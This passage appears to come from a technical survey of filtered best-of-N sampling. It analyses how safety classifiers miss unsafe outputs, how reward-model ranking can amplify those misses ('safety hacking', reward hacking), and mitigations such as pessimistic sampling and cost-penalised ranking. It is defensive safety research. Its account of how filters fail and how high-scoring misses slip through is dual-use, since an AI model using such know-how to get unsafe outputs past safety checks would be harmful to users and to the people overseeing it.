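ECE also combines errors on safe and unsafe content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models and dedicated guards on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Among the five ranked general-purpose models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 12.7%, but its ECE was 6.3% on benign items and 31.0% on harmful ones, and it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ECE, at 36.8%, but missed only 8% of harmful items because it flagged nearly everything. An operator who picked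 the model with the lower ECE of these two would miss about seven times as many harmful items.

Dedicated guard models were better calibrated on average, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. These rates partly reflect differences in policy, since ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm. An operator with a broader policy would still count harmful items outside a guard's policy as misses.

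A model's confidence may be least informative where its errors are most dangerous. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that models answering medical questions gave fewer dangerous answers when supplied with clean evidence, but still reported more than 80% confidence in the dangerous answers that remained. This is only indirect evidence about safety classifiers, which filter outputs rather than answer questions.

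### Why a stricter threshold does not catch confident misses

The filter can reject an unsafe output with a safety score of 0.99 only if the threshold is above 0.99. If the classifier scores that output like an ordinary safe answer, many safe answers will have similar scores, and the filter will reject them too.

The bell curves from the previous section show the size of the effect. Suppose the scores of 98% of unsafe outputs still follow the unsafe curve, but the scores of the other 2% follow the safe curve.

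| FPR | FNR without confident misses | FNR with confident misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 11.7% |
| 27% | 1% | 2.4% |
| 57% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Confident misses hardly matter at a lenient threshold, but they make up about nine tenths of the remaining misses at the strictest one. Moving from the second row to the third rejects an additional 30% of safe outputs and reduces the FNR by a factor of about 2.5 instead of ten.

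Some guards have almost no usable range of thresholds. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) tested a guard for text and images that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When Na limited false alarms to 1% of safe content, the guard's recall, the share of harmful content it catches, fell to about a tenth of its previous level. If such a guard scores an unsafe output as completely safe, that output is tied with most safe outputs, and no threshold can separate them.

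Na's own guard produces its score in a single pass and spreads its scores more evenly, with an expected calibration error of 4.3%. It was still wrong on 5.5% of the half of cases where its confidence was highest. The corresponding error rate for OLMo-2-7B in Hu's test was 24.7%.

Recalibrating the scores doesn't help separate these outputs. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the log-odds of every score by the same number. Hu found that it cut the ECE of general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but didn't change the order of the scores, so the ROC curve stayed the same. With a temperature of 3, for example, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82, so a filter with b = 0.95 would reject that output. Keeping the old scores and raising b to 0.99985 would reject exactly the same outputs. Recalibration helps by making the threshold easier to interpret.

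### How many examples it takes to certify a low miss rate

An operator needs many unsafe examples to show that the FNR is low. If the true FNR is f, the classifier catches all of n independent unsafe examples with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. A classifier that catches all of 100 examples could therefore still have an FNR of 3%. Showing that the FNR is at most 1% takes about 300 examples without a miss, and showing that it is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000.

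Published tests are often too small to support strong claims. Hu's benchmark has about 100 harmful items from each of its seven sources, so even if a guard caught every item from one source, we could certify only that its miss rate on that source is below about 3%. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a miss rate of 1.63% for its guard, from six misses among 369 violations. The 95% upper limit is about 3.2%, almost twice the reported rate.

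Certifying the FNR on severe outputs is harder still. In the severity example, the FNR on severe outputs would have to be 1% for the severe class to contribute no more than the mild class. Certifying that rate would take 300 severe examples without a miss. Since only one draw in 10,000 is severe, collecting them would take about three million samples from the generator. Testers could write severe examples by hand, but these might be easier or harder to detect than the model's own.

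The examples must also be independent. If the classifier tends to miss either most of the unsafe outputs to a prompt or none of them, 300 outputs to ten prompts count as fewer than 300 independent tests. If it always misses all or none, the effective sample size is ten, and a perfect result shows only that the FNR is below about 26%. The 3/n limit also doesn't hold if the operator tried several thresholds on the same examples and kept one with no misses. A valid test then needs fresh examples or a method that accounts for the choice, such as conformal calibration.

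Operators can label fewer outputs by testing the whole pipeline. To guarantee an unsafe rate of at most 0.1% with a hundred candidates using the bound Nη, they need to show that η is at most 1 in 100,000, which takes 300,000 labelled draws without a missed unsafe output. Testing only the outputs that the pipeline returns takes 3,000 labels, although the pipeline still has to generate 300,000 candidates. The result then applies only to that N, threshold and reward model, so changing any of them requires a new test.

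### Wrong labels and unrepresentative test outputs

The 3/n limit assumes correct labels, and even a few wrong ones matter when the miss rate is low. If 1% of the examples labelled unsafe are actually safe, a perfect classifier will accept them, and its measured FNR will be about 1%.

Labelling errors are more dangerous when they hide the classifier's misses. Suppose a classifier misses 20 of 1,000 unsafe outputs, and the labeller mistakes 15 of those 20 for safe ones. The measured miss rate is then 5 of 985, or 0.5%, when the true rate is 2%. Audits by another language model carry this risk, and a larger test set would repeat the error while making the estimate look more precise.

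Hu had two language models relabel 150 of the benchmark's items. The models' chance-corrected agreement with the original labels corresponds to disagreement on about 6% of items, twice the 3% limit that a perfect score on 100 examples would give.

A formal guarantee on error rates covers only the errors that the labelling method can detect. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that turn questions into database queries and abstain when their confidence is low. They set the confidence threshold so that at most 10% of questions would receive a wrong answer, counting an answer as correct if the query returned the expected result on one test database. When two database experts judged the answers, the error rates were 20.0% and 17.2% for the two models. Checking each query on several databases was stricter but still unreliable, since the experts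 rejected 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted and approved most of those it rejected. The gap may differ in size for safety labels, but guarantees based on them have the same limitation.

A correctly labelled test can also mislead if its outputs differ from those the classifier will filter in use. In the 2024 calibration study, Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 17.1% to 36.5% depending on which of ten models had written the responses. Verdicts also depend on the surrounding text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to the text that guards were judging, as many deployed systems do. With five documents, guards that screen prompts changed their verdict on about 14% of safe queries, and harmless Wikipedia articles pushed verdicts towards "safe", so the guards missed some unsafe content.

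The change can also increase refusals. *UniGuard* (2026) tuned a confidence threshold on development data and then applied it to unfamiliar formats, including agent tasks. An uncalibrated guard was less confident on these formats, so it would have sent most cases to a human or a stronger model for review.

A certified miss rate can be too low if the unsafe outputs in deployment differ from those in the test. If no kind of unsafe output is more than r times as common among unsafe outputs in deployment as in the test, the FNR in deployment is at most r times the FNR in the test, and the limit of 3/n becomes 3r/n. For example, if a new jailbreak makes an unusual phrasing 20 times as common, a test with 3,000 unsafe outputs and no misses certifies an FNR of at most 2% instead of 0.1%. If the phrasing never appeared in the test, r has no upper limit, and the test puts no limit on how often the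 classifier misses that phrasing.

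## How ranking the accepted outputs can favour the unsafe ones

The pipeline returns a missed unsafe output only if that output has a higher reward score than every safe output that passed the filter. Suppose 40 outputs pass and one of them is unsafe. If reward scores are unrelated to safety, each of the 40 is equally likely to rank first, so the pipeline returns the unsafe one 2.5% of the time, as a random pick would. Ranking raises this rate if the highest scores tend to go to missed unsafe outputs, and lowers it if they tend to go to safe ones.

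Wachi and colleagues use the term "safety hacking" for any case in which a pipeline returns an unsafe output that passed the learned safety check. The name echoes reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a flawed measure of quality without delivering that quality. It doesn't imply an attacker or any intent by the model. The definition also covers a random pick of an unsafe output that the check missed, so safety hacking can occur without any amplification from ranking. Showing that ranking does harm therefore requires comparing its pick with a random pick from the same accepted outputs.

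A group with a low average reward score can still produce the winner if its scores vary widely, because only the best score in each group matters. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) describes a similar problem, in which a decision maker chooses among candidates from two groups using unbiased estimates of their quality, but the estimates for one group are noisier. If the groups are equally large and equally good, the highest estimate out of many will usually belong to the noisier group.

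### Bounds from the upper tails

Wachi and colleagues describe the contest with two quantities, which depend on a reward score t:

- S(t) is the probability that one sampled output is safe, passes the filter and has a reward score above t.
- M(t) is the probability that one sampled output is unsafe, passes the filter and has a reward score above t.

These are the upper tails of the two groups. Each combines how common the group is with how often its members score highly. For N independent samples, the probability P of returning an unsafe output lies between two bounds:

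P ≥ (1 − S(t))^N − (1 − S(t) − M(t))^N

P ≤ 1 − (1 − M(t))^N + (1 − S(t) − M(t))^N

The lower bound is the chance that at least one missed output scores above t and no safe output does, since the ranking must then select a missed output. The upper bound is one minus the chance that at least one safe output scores above t and no missed output does, since the ranking must then select a safe one. Both bounds hold for every t, but the t that gives the tightest lower bound may not give the tightest upper bound.

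In the simplest case, no safe output scores above some t, but 1% of all samples are missed unsafe outputs that do. The lower bound is then 1 − 0.99^N, so the pipeline returns an unsafe output at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and at least 99% of the time at N = 500. Even a filter with an FNR of 1.7% lets through enough unsafe outputs for this to happen on a jailbreak for which 60% of outputs are unsafe, provided that all the missed ones score above t.

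A rougher version of the bounds uses only expected counts. Suppose an operator expects that, among the N candidates, 0.1 safe outputs and 3 unsafe outputs that the classifier missed will score above some threshold. The chance of returning an unsafe output is then at least (1 − 0.1)(1 − e^−3), or about 86%. If the operator expects 5 safe outputs and 0.05 missed unsafe ones above the threshold, the chance is at most 0.05 + e^−5, or about 6%.

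Wachi and colleagues suggest using these counts as a diagnostic. The operator would sample many outputs for a prompt, then label the highest-reward accepted outputs as safe or unsafe. This takes far fewer labels than estimating the FNR, because lower-ranked outputs cannot be selected when N is large. But the result applies only to the prompts and reward model tested.

### When unsafe selection becomes certain

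As N grows, the winning score rises, so the outcome depends on higher and higher parts of the two tails. Wachi and colleagues prove that P tends to 1 if t can be raised along with N so that the expected number of safe outputs above t, N·S(t), shrinks to zero while the expected number of missed ones, N·M(t), grows without limit. This requires missed outputs to outnumber safe ones by an ever larger factor towards the top of the reward scale.

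The condition doesn't depend on how many missed outputs there are in total. If they are rare, they still come to dominate the top-ranked outputs, but only at a larger N. If the ratio between the tails instead approaches a constant, so does the unsafe share. For example, if one in ten accepted outputs above any sufficiently high score is unsafe, P approaches 10%.

The result also applies to a mixture of prompts. If the condition holds for 5% of them, the overall rate of unsafe selections eventually reaches at least 5%, even if ranking works perfectly on the other 95%.

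Taken literally, the limit has little to do with real systems. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, point out that a language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can produce only finitely many outputs. With unlimited samples, safety therefore depends only on the single highest-scoring output that passes the filter. No operator will ever sample enough to find that output. The bounds for a given N are more useful because they concern scores that occur in practice.

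### Tiny average errors in both models

One might hope that a sufficiently accurate classifier and reward model would rule this out. Wachi and colleagues show that average accuracy cannot do so for every N, using a generator with only two possible outputs:

| Output | Share of samples | Safety score | True quality | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 − ε | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | ε | b | 0 | ξ |

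The classifier scores the safe output correctly but gives the unsafe one a score of b, just enough to pass, so its root-mean-square error is b√ε. The reward model also scores the safe output correctly but overrates the unsafe one by ξ, which can be any positive number, so its root-mean-square error is ξ√ε. Both errors shrink to zero as ε does.

Both outputs always pass the filter, and the unsafe one always outranks the safe one. The pipeline therefore returns the unsafe output whenever it appears among the N candidates, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. Drawing at least (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) samples makes this probability at least 1 − δ.

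With ε = 1/10,000, b = 0.8 and ξ = 0.01, the classifier's error is 0.008 and the reward model's is 0.0001. Both models would score very well on a test set, yet the pipeline returns the unsafe output 63% of the time at N = 10,000 and 99% at about N = 46,000.

The size of ξ makes no difference because ranking uses only the order of the scores. A reward model that slightly overrates the unsafe output does as much damage as one that greatly overrates it, so the average error cannot show whether a mistake changes which output is chosen.

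A more accurate classifier still helps at any fixed N. With ten candidates, the same pipeline returns the unsafe output only 0.1% of the time, and halving ε would halve that. But the construction shows that no nonzero average error is low enough to let an operator safely increase N without limit.

### Larger reward errors on the missed outputs

The two-output case is artificial because the reward model always scores the unsafe output higher. Wachi and colleagues also analyse a milder case, in which the reward model makes random errors that have bell-shaped upper tails and are larger on missed unsafe outputs than on safe ones.

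The largest of n normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ grows roughly like σ√(2 ln n), so the largest error in the group with the larger σ exceeds the other group's by a slowly growing amount. Safe outputs may have higher true quality, but this advantage is bounded if true quality stays within a fixed range. The difference in errors eventually exceeds it, and P tends to 1. The same happens even if missed outputs are very rare, since a smaller n reduces the logarithm only slightly.

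A reward model could plausibly make large errors on missed outputs, because outputs odd enough to be misclassified as safe may also be unlike anything in its training data. Wachi and colleagues assume the difference in this part of their theory. In their experiments with language models, they compare the scores directly, without separating error from true quality.

In the case that Wachi and colleagues analyse, normally distributed errors are enough to make selection fail because they are larger on the outputs that the pipeline should avoid. Normal errors did not have this effect in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which simulated best-of-N selection without a filter, for N up to 65,536, with reward errors that were independent of true value. The true value of the selected sample kept rising with N. When the errors instead followed a Lévy distribution, which produces extreme values far more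 often, the true value never rose significantly above zero.

### The three-class example as N grows

The three-class example from the beginning has exactly this structure, since the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on safe outputs and 1.0 on missed unsafe ones. Together with the shares and true values of the two classes, this gives the following upper tails:

| Reward score above | Safe outputs per 100,000 samples | Missed outputs per 100,000 samples |
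|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19,500 | 274 |
| 1.2 | 887 | 159 |
| 1.4 | 53 | 115 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 81 |

Most outputs with ordinary scores are safe. Unsafe outputs become the majority somewhere between 1.2 and 1.4, and almost all outputs scoring above 1.6 are unsafe. The top-ranked output usually comes from the upper rows when there are few candidates and from the lower rows when there are many.

Wachi and colleagues simulated the pipeline 5,000 times for each N. Among returned outputs, the unsafe share rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192, and the average true value fell from 0.786 to 0.200, the value of a missed output. The exact share at N = 1 is κ, or 2.5%, and the small difference is sampling noise. Calculating the probabilities directly fills in the steps between:

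| N | Unsafe share of returned outputs | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.785 |
| 4 | 1.9% | 0.788 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 0.786 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.715 |
| 1,000 | 69% | 0.388 |
| 8,192 | over 99.9% | 0.200 |

Ranking slightly reduces the share of unsafe outputs at first. With only a few candidates, a typical missed output has a low reward score and loses to a typical safe one. The unsafe share returns to its starting level only after N = 10. An operator who tested ranking with up to ten candidates would see no harm, but would get unsafe outputs most of the time after moving to a thousand.

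The general bounds are reasonably tight in this example. At N = 1,000, the best choices of t give a lower bound of 57% and an upper bound of 76%, and the true value is 69%.

Wachi and colleagues then varied the standard deviation of the missed outputs' reward scores. At 0.2, the same as for safe outputs, sampling more candidates made the pipeline safer, although the filter still missed unsafe outputs at the same rate. Unsafe selections fell to zero by N = 32, and the average true value settled at 0.8. At N = 8,192, the unsafe share of selections was 69.7% with a standard deviation of 0.6 and 99.98% with 1.2.

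The spread also determines how many samples it takes before missed outputs are selected more often than safe ones. If it were 0.3 instead of 1.0, missed outputs would still have the larger errors, and in theory the probability of selecting an unsafe output would still approach 1 as N grows. But the two tails would cross so far up the scale that it would take tens of trillions of samples for a missed output to become as likely to be selected as a safe one. At any practical N, ranking would suppress the missed outputs. To predict whether ranking does harm, an operator therefore needs to know both which group has the larger errors and by how much they differ.

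### The experiment with Qwen and Llama Guard

Wachi and colleagues tested whether real reward models behave like the dangerous version of this example in their experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered 256 outputs per prompt at b = 0.95, and Beaver ranked the accepted outputs. Of the 893 harmful prompts, drawn from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, they used 179 for calibration and the other 714 for testing. The HarmBench classifier judged which accepted outputs were unsafe.

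To get results for smaller N, they shuffled each set of 256 outputs 100 times and took the first N each time. They also ran a control that picked at random among the accepted outputs. All the rates below exclude refusals.

With Beaver, the unsafe share of returned outputs rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256, increasingly exceeding the share for the random pick. Beaver's own scores for the returned outputs improved as N grew, but scores from GPT-5-mini, which rated both usefulness and safety, fell.

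The pipeline can return an unsafe output in two ways, which Wachi and colleagues counted separately. Either every accepted output is unsafe, so there is no safe one to rank first, or some are safe but an unsafe one ranks first. The researchers repeated the experiment with a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and with a different filter, Google's ShieldGemma-2B.

| Filter | Reward model | Unsafe share, N = 1 | Unsafe share, N = 256 | Only unsafe outputs accepted, N = 256 | Unsafe outranks safe, N = 256 |
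|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The last two columns should add up to the one before them, apart from rounding.

Wachi and colleagues attribute the increase under Beaver mainly to unsafe outputs outranking safe ones. The split is weaker evidence for this than it appears. With one candidate there is nothing to outrank, so the last column starts at zero and all unsafe selections fall under the other heading. As N grows, most prompts gain at least one safe accepted output, so unsafe selections move into the last column even if the choice is random. Under Skywork the last column also rises, from zero to 5.3%, while the total falls.

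Swapping the reward models gives stronger evidence. The candidates, the filter's decisions and the safety labels stayed the same, so only the ranking can explain the difference between 13.4% and 6.8%, which is just under 50 unsafe selections on 714 prompts. Even if the two reward models had failed on entirely different prompts, the gap would be almost four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

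The reward scores fit the theory. Among outputs that passed Llama Guard, the unsafe ones had the heavier upper tail under Beaver, and the safe ones had it under Skywork. With 256 outputs per prompt, we can tell which group has the heavier tail at the scores that determined the experiment's results, but not what would happen at much larger N. Wachi and colleagues don't claim that selecting with Skywork would stay safe at that scale.

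### The repeat with ShieldGemma

When Wachi and colleagues repeated the experiment with ShieldGemma, they chose the threshold on the calibration prompts so that about as many outputs passed as with Llama Guard (82.4% against 83.0%). More of the accepted outputs were unsafe (12.1% against 9.1%), but ranking with Beaver raised the unsafe share by only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 4.3 with Llama Guard.

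The reported percentages also show how many prompts the ranking could affect. At N = 256, 705 prompts had at least one accepted output. For 421 of them every accepted output was safe, and for seven every one was unsafe, so the reward model made no difference to safety on these prompts. The other 277 had both safe and unsafe accepted outputs, and an unsafe one ranked first on 97 of them (35%). A reward model that always ranked unsafe outputs above safe ones would have put an unsafe output first on about 40% of the 705 prompts, and one that did the opposite would have done so on 1%. Beaver's rate was 14.8%, well below the worst case but also well above the best.

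The 2.7-point increase is uncertain. The standard errors are 1.0 points for the rate at N = 1 and 1.3 points for the rate at N = 256, so if the two rates were independent, the increase would be 1.6 times its standard error. The comparison is probably more precise than that because both rates come from the same prompts and outputs, but Wachi and colleagues don't report a standard error for the difference. They treat the repeat as a check on the pattern, and it is too weak to serve as separate confirmation.

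### Why Beaver and Skywork may differ

Beaver comes from a training method that separates helpfulness from harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which introduced the method, crowdworkers compared answers on each criterion separately, and agreed with one another more often than when they gave a single overall preference. The method trains a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a second model, called a cost model, on the harmlessness comparisons, then uses the two together.

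Wachi and colleagues used the reward model without its paired model and relied on Llama Guard for safety. The most "helpful" output for a harmful request is often one that complies. Many of the safe accepted outputs are presumably polite refusals from Qwen, which a model trained only on helpfulness is unlikely to rank highly. If Llama Guard misses an output that complies, Beaver may well rank it first. This would explain the heavier unsafe tail without any unusual errors, since Beaver would be ranking outputs as it was trained to. Wachi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

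*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a broader notion of quality, evaluating its reward models on a benchmark that covers safety as well as factuality, mathematics and instruction following. A reward model that already prefers safe answers acts as a second check on unsafe outputs that the filter misses.

That preference may not carry over to other Skywork models or other tasks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that accuracy kept improving with N on nearly all its tests of correctness. But Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested small reward models on grade-school mathematics problems, including two from the Skywork-V2 series with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, and found that accuracy rose and then fell as N grew. With the best-performing reward model, it peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at N = 512. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%. None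 of these tests involved a safety filter, but they show that ranking can fail badly even when helpfulness and safety don't conflict in the task.

More direct evidence comes from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, in which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models only on helpfulness labels and used them for best-of-N without a filter. A cost model from the Beaver family rated the selected outputs as highly harmful. It rated those selected with a harm penalty in the ranking as much safer.

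GPT-4o-mini's judgements of outputs for the same 1,024 prompts differed little between the two rankings. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini blends helpfulness and safety into a single measure of quality. Its helpfulness and safety ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. Their explanation is reasonable, but the Beaver cost model isn't neutral either, because it comes from the same line of work as the data used to train the rankers. How much more harmful the outputs appear under helpfulness-only ranking therefore depends partly on which model judges them.

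### How far the language-model results generalise

The same concern applies to the HarmBench classifier, because ranking selects for high reward scores and some high-scoring outputs may be ones that the classifier wrongly flags. Suppose it tends to flag detailed, cooperative answers even when they are harmless, and Beaver gives such answers high scores. Ranking would then raise the measured unsafe share without making the pipeline less safe. With Skywork, the error could lower the measured share instead. Human labels for the few hundred outputs that the pipelines returned at N = 256 would settle much of this at modest cost. The falling scores from a second judge, GPT-5-mini, are some evidence that the outputs do become less safe, but its rubric gives useless answers the same score as unsafe ones, so useless answers may explain part of the decline.

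The percentages also depend on the prompts and the generator. All 714 prompts were harmful requests, and the generator, a small model from 2024, often responded with unsafe outputs that the filter accepted. With ordinary prompts, or a newer generator that rarely complies with harmful requests, the filter would miss fewer unsafe outputs, so the absolute rates would probably be lower. The direction of the effect could be the same, since it depends on whether the safe or the unsafe accepted outputs have higher reward scores. Measuring the effect in current systems would require a new experiment. The existing results come from a single team's preprint.

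Systems that revise their own drafts might find high-scoring misses faster than random sampling does. Wachi and colleagues raise this possibility but do not measure it, and neither the theory nor the experiment covers such systems.

### A similar test with robots

The closest independent test of filtering and ranking comes from robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm that must complete household tasks without touching obstacles or people's hands. At each step, a model proposes N short sequences of movements, a simulator predicts the outcome of each, and the robot carries out one of them.

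Khattar and colleagues deliberately made the predicting simulator inaccurate, for example by adding random errors of about 10 centimetres to the positions of objects. They then checked the movements in an accurate simulator, so they knew which ones were truly unsafe. This is an advantage over any experiment that relies on a learned judge. However, the errors were artificial, so their frequency is weak evidence about real robots.

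One of their selection rules is effectively filtered best-of-N. It discards every candidate that the inaccurate simulator predicts to be unsafe, then picks the remaining one with the most predicted progress on the task. On the same recorded decisions, it chose an unsafe movement 95 times when given five candidates and 161 times when given 75.

Some of that increase may not be due to ranking. With five candidates, the filter rejected everything at 268 decisions, and Khattar and colleagues left these out of the count. With 75 candidates, the filter always accepted at least one, so these decisions, which are probably among the more dangerous ones, were counted. If the robot chose an unsafe movement at a quarter of them, they would account for the whole increase. Picking at random among the accepted movements would have separated the effect of ranking from the effect of counting these extra decisions.

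In a second set of tests, the robot ranked movements by a weighted sum of predicted safety and progress. As N increased, the number of unsafe movements that the simulator had predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. The number of decisions was nearly constant in these tests, so missing decisions cannot explain the rise. On one task, placing a banana, the share of attempts with a safety violation rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50, but this task was among the worst cases and had only ten attempts per setting.

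Across all 60 test cases and all three kinds of simulator error, however, the share of attempts with a violation fell slightly, from 10.3% at N = 1 to 9.1% at N = 75. With an accurate simulator it fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed about four fifths of the possible improvement.

This is consistent with the rise in missed unsafe movements. At N = 1 the robot has to carry out its only candidate, however dangerous it looks. With more candidates, it can avoid movements that the simulator correctly predicts to be unsafe, and in these tests that benefit was slightly larger than the harm from the additional misses. A language-model pipeline already has the filter at N = 1 and can refuse, so adding candidates brings fewer refusals and better-ranked answers, but no comparable gain in safety to offset the misses.

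## Ways to limit the selection of missed unsafe outputs

### Choosing at random among the accepted outputs

The simplest way to prevent amplification is to ignore the reward model and return a random accepted output. For a given prompt, this keeps the unsafe share at κ for every N, but it loses the quality that ranking would have added. The three-class example doesn't show this loss because all its safe outputs have the same true value of 0.8. If the quality of accepted outputs were instead normally distributed and the reward model measured it accurately, the best of 16 accepted outputs would on average be about 1.8 standard deviations better than a random one.

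### Constrained pessimistic sampling

Wachi and colleagues propose a compromise, constrained pessimistic sampling. It favours outputs with high rewards but limits how much more often it returns them than a random pick would. Huang and colleagues had developed a similar method for best-of-N without a filter. The filtered version works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and discard those with a safety score below b. If none is left, refuse.
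2. Clip the rewards of the survivors. Any reward above a fixed upper limit becomes that limit, and any reward below a fixed lower limit becomes the lower one. The distance between the limits is the reward span.
3. Give each survivor the weight max(0, (reward − λ)/β). The operator chooses β in advance, and the algorithm finds the λ at which the weights average exactly 1.
4. Divide each weight by the number of survivors to get a probability, and sample one output with these probabilities.

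Suppose four outputs pass the filter, with the clipped rewards in the first column of the table. With β = 1, λ is 0.1 and the weights are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.9. The table also shows how often the method returns each output.

| Clipped reward | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 17.5% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 22.5% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 27% | 47.5% | 100% |

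A large β makes the choice almost random, and a small one turns it back into ranking.

No weight can exceed 1 + span/β, because the weights must average 1, and they would all be above 1 if λ were more than β below the lower clipping limit. With a span of 4 and β = 1, the largest possible weight is 5. A single missed unsafe output among 100 outputs that pass the filter then has at most a 5% chance of being returned, even if its reward is as high as clipping allows, whereas plain ranking would return it every time.

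### How far the unsafe share can move from κ

Wachi and colleagues turn this idea into a bound that holds for any way of choosing among accepted outputs. The weight of an output is how many times more often the method returns it than a random pick would. The coverage coefficient, C, is the average squared weight over the accepted outputs. It equals 1 for a random pick and grows as the method concentrates on fewer outputs. If P(unsafe) is the unsafe share of returned outputs, then

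|P(unsafe) − κ| ≤ √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ))

The proof uses the fact that the difference between P(unsafe) and κ is the covariance between an output's weight and an indicator that is 1 for unsafe outputs and 0 for safe ones. This covariance cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, which are √(C − 1) and √(κ(1 − κ)).

If no two rewards are equal, ranking m accepted outputs gives C = m²/(2m − 1), or roughly m/2, so the bound becomes useless as N grows. Under constrained pessimistic sampling, C is at most 1 + span/β for every N. With β = 1 and a span of 4, C is at most 5, about the same as when ranking nine or ten accepted outputs.

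In the three-class example, these settings limit the unsafe share to about 34%. The simulated share was between 1.5% and 2.4% for all N up to 8,192. The 34% bound is loose partly because it ignores the cap on individual weights. If no weight exceeds 5, missed outputs can make up at most 5κ, or 12.5%, of what the method returns. For constrained pessimistic sampling, this simpler limit is tighter than the first bound whenever it is below 100%.

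The observed share is lower still because, at β = 1, every survivor keeps some weight. The result then depends on each group's average reward instead of its extremes. Missed outputs average about 0.5 after clipping and safe ones 0.8, so the method returns missed outputs slightly less often than a random pick does. Lowering β makes the extremes count again:

| Method | Unsafe share at N = 8,192 | Limit from the largest weight |
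|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, β = 1 | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.1 | 4.2% | None |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.02 | 15.2% | None |
| Plain ranking | 99.96% | None |

This protection limits the gain in quality. As long as every accepted output keeps some weight, the method raises the average clipped reward by the variance of the rewards divided by β. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2 and β is 1, the gain is 0.04, while ranking a hundred accepted outputs would gain about 0.50. Wachi and colleagues found the highest true value in their example at β between 0.5 and 1, but this is weak evidence about other settings because their example left almost no quality to gain. The right β also depends on the units of the reward model's scores, so an operator cannot copy it from one model to another without rescaling them.

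In the Qwen experiment with Beaver as the reward model, constrained pessimistic sampling with β = 1 kept the unsafe share closer to that of the random pick than plain ranking did. With Skywork it did worse than plain ranking, at 8.7% unsafe against 6.8% with 256 candidates. Skywork tends to rank safe outputs first, so selecting its top-ranked outputs more often makes the pipeline safer. The bound limits movement away from κ in both directions, so a method that satisfies it also loses much of the benefit of a good ranking. An operator can tell which case applies by labelling the highest-reward accepted outputs, as described in the previous section.

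### Subtracting a safety cost from the reward

Skywork's preference for safe outputs was a by-product of its training. An operator can instead build such a preference into the ranking. Chittepu and colleagues do this in LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), published in July 2026. The system uses a cost model's estimate of harm and ranks outputs by

score = reward − w × cost

The penalty weight w sets how much reward an output needs to make up for one unit of cost. Operators usually choose such weights by hand. LARA derives w from a budget for the average cost:

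1. Sample several outputs for each of a set of calibration prompts, and score them with both models.
2. For a trial value of w, weight each output by exp((reward − w × cost)/β), so that outputs with better combined scores count for more. As before, a smaller β means stronger selection.
3. Calculate the weighted average cost for each prompt, then average over prompts.
4. If the result is over budget, raise w. If it is under budget, lower w, but not below zero.

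Raising w never increases the average cost in step 3, so a binary search finds the right value quickly. For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave w = 0.6. On test prompts from BeaverTails, smaller weights exceeded the budget, and larger ones met it but gave less helpful answers. A weight of 2.0 reduced helpfulness for little further gain in harmlessness when scored by the Beaver models, but not when scored by GPT-4o-mini.

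Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimated w approaches the ideal one as the numbers of prompts and outputs grow. The constants in the theorem are too large for it to be useful in choosing the size of a calibration set. Even if all rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search covers only weights up to 1, one error term stays above 0.1 until there are about 240 million outputs per prompt.

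A limit on average cost guarantees less than a filter does. At w = 0.6, an output whose cost is 5 higher than another's is still preferred if its reward is more than 3 higher. The average can also hide severe outputs. For example, ninety outputs with a cost of −1 and ten with a cost of 9 have an average cost of zero. Strictly speaking, the limit applies to the exponentially weighted distribution in step 2, which best-of-N only approximates. Because the strength of best-of-N selection depends on N, the operator should measure the average cost again at the N in use.

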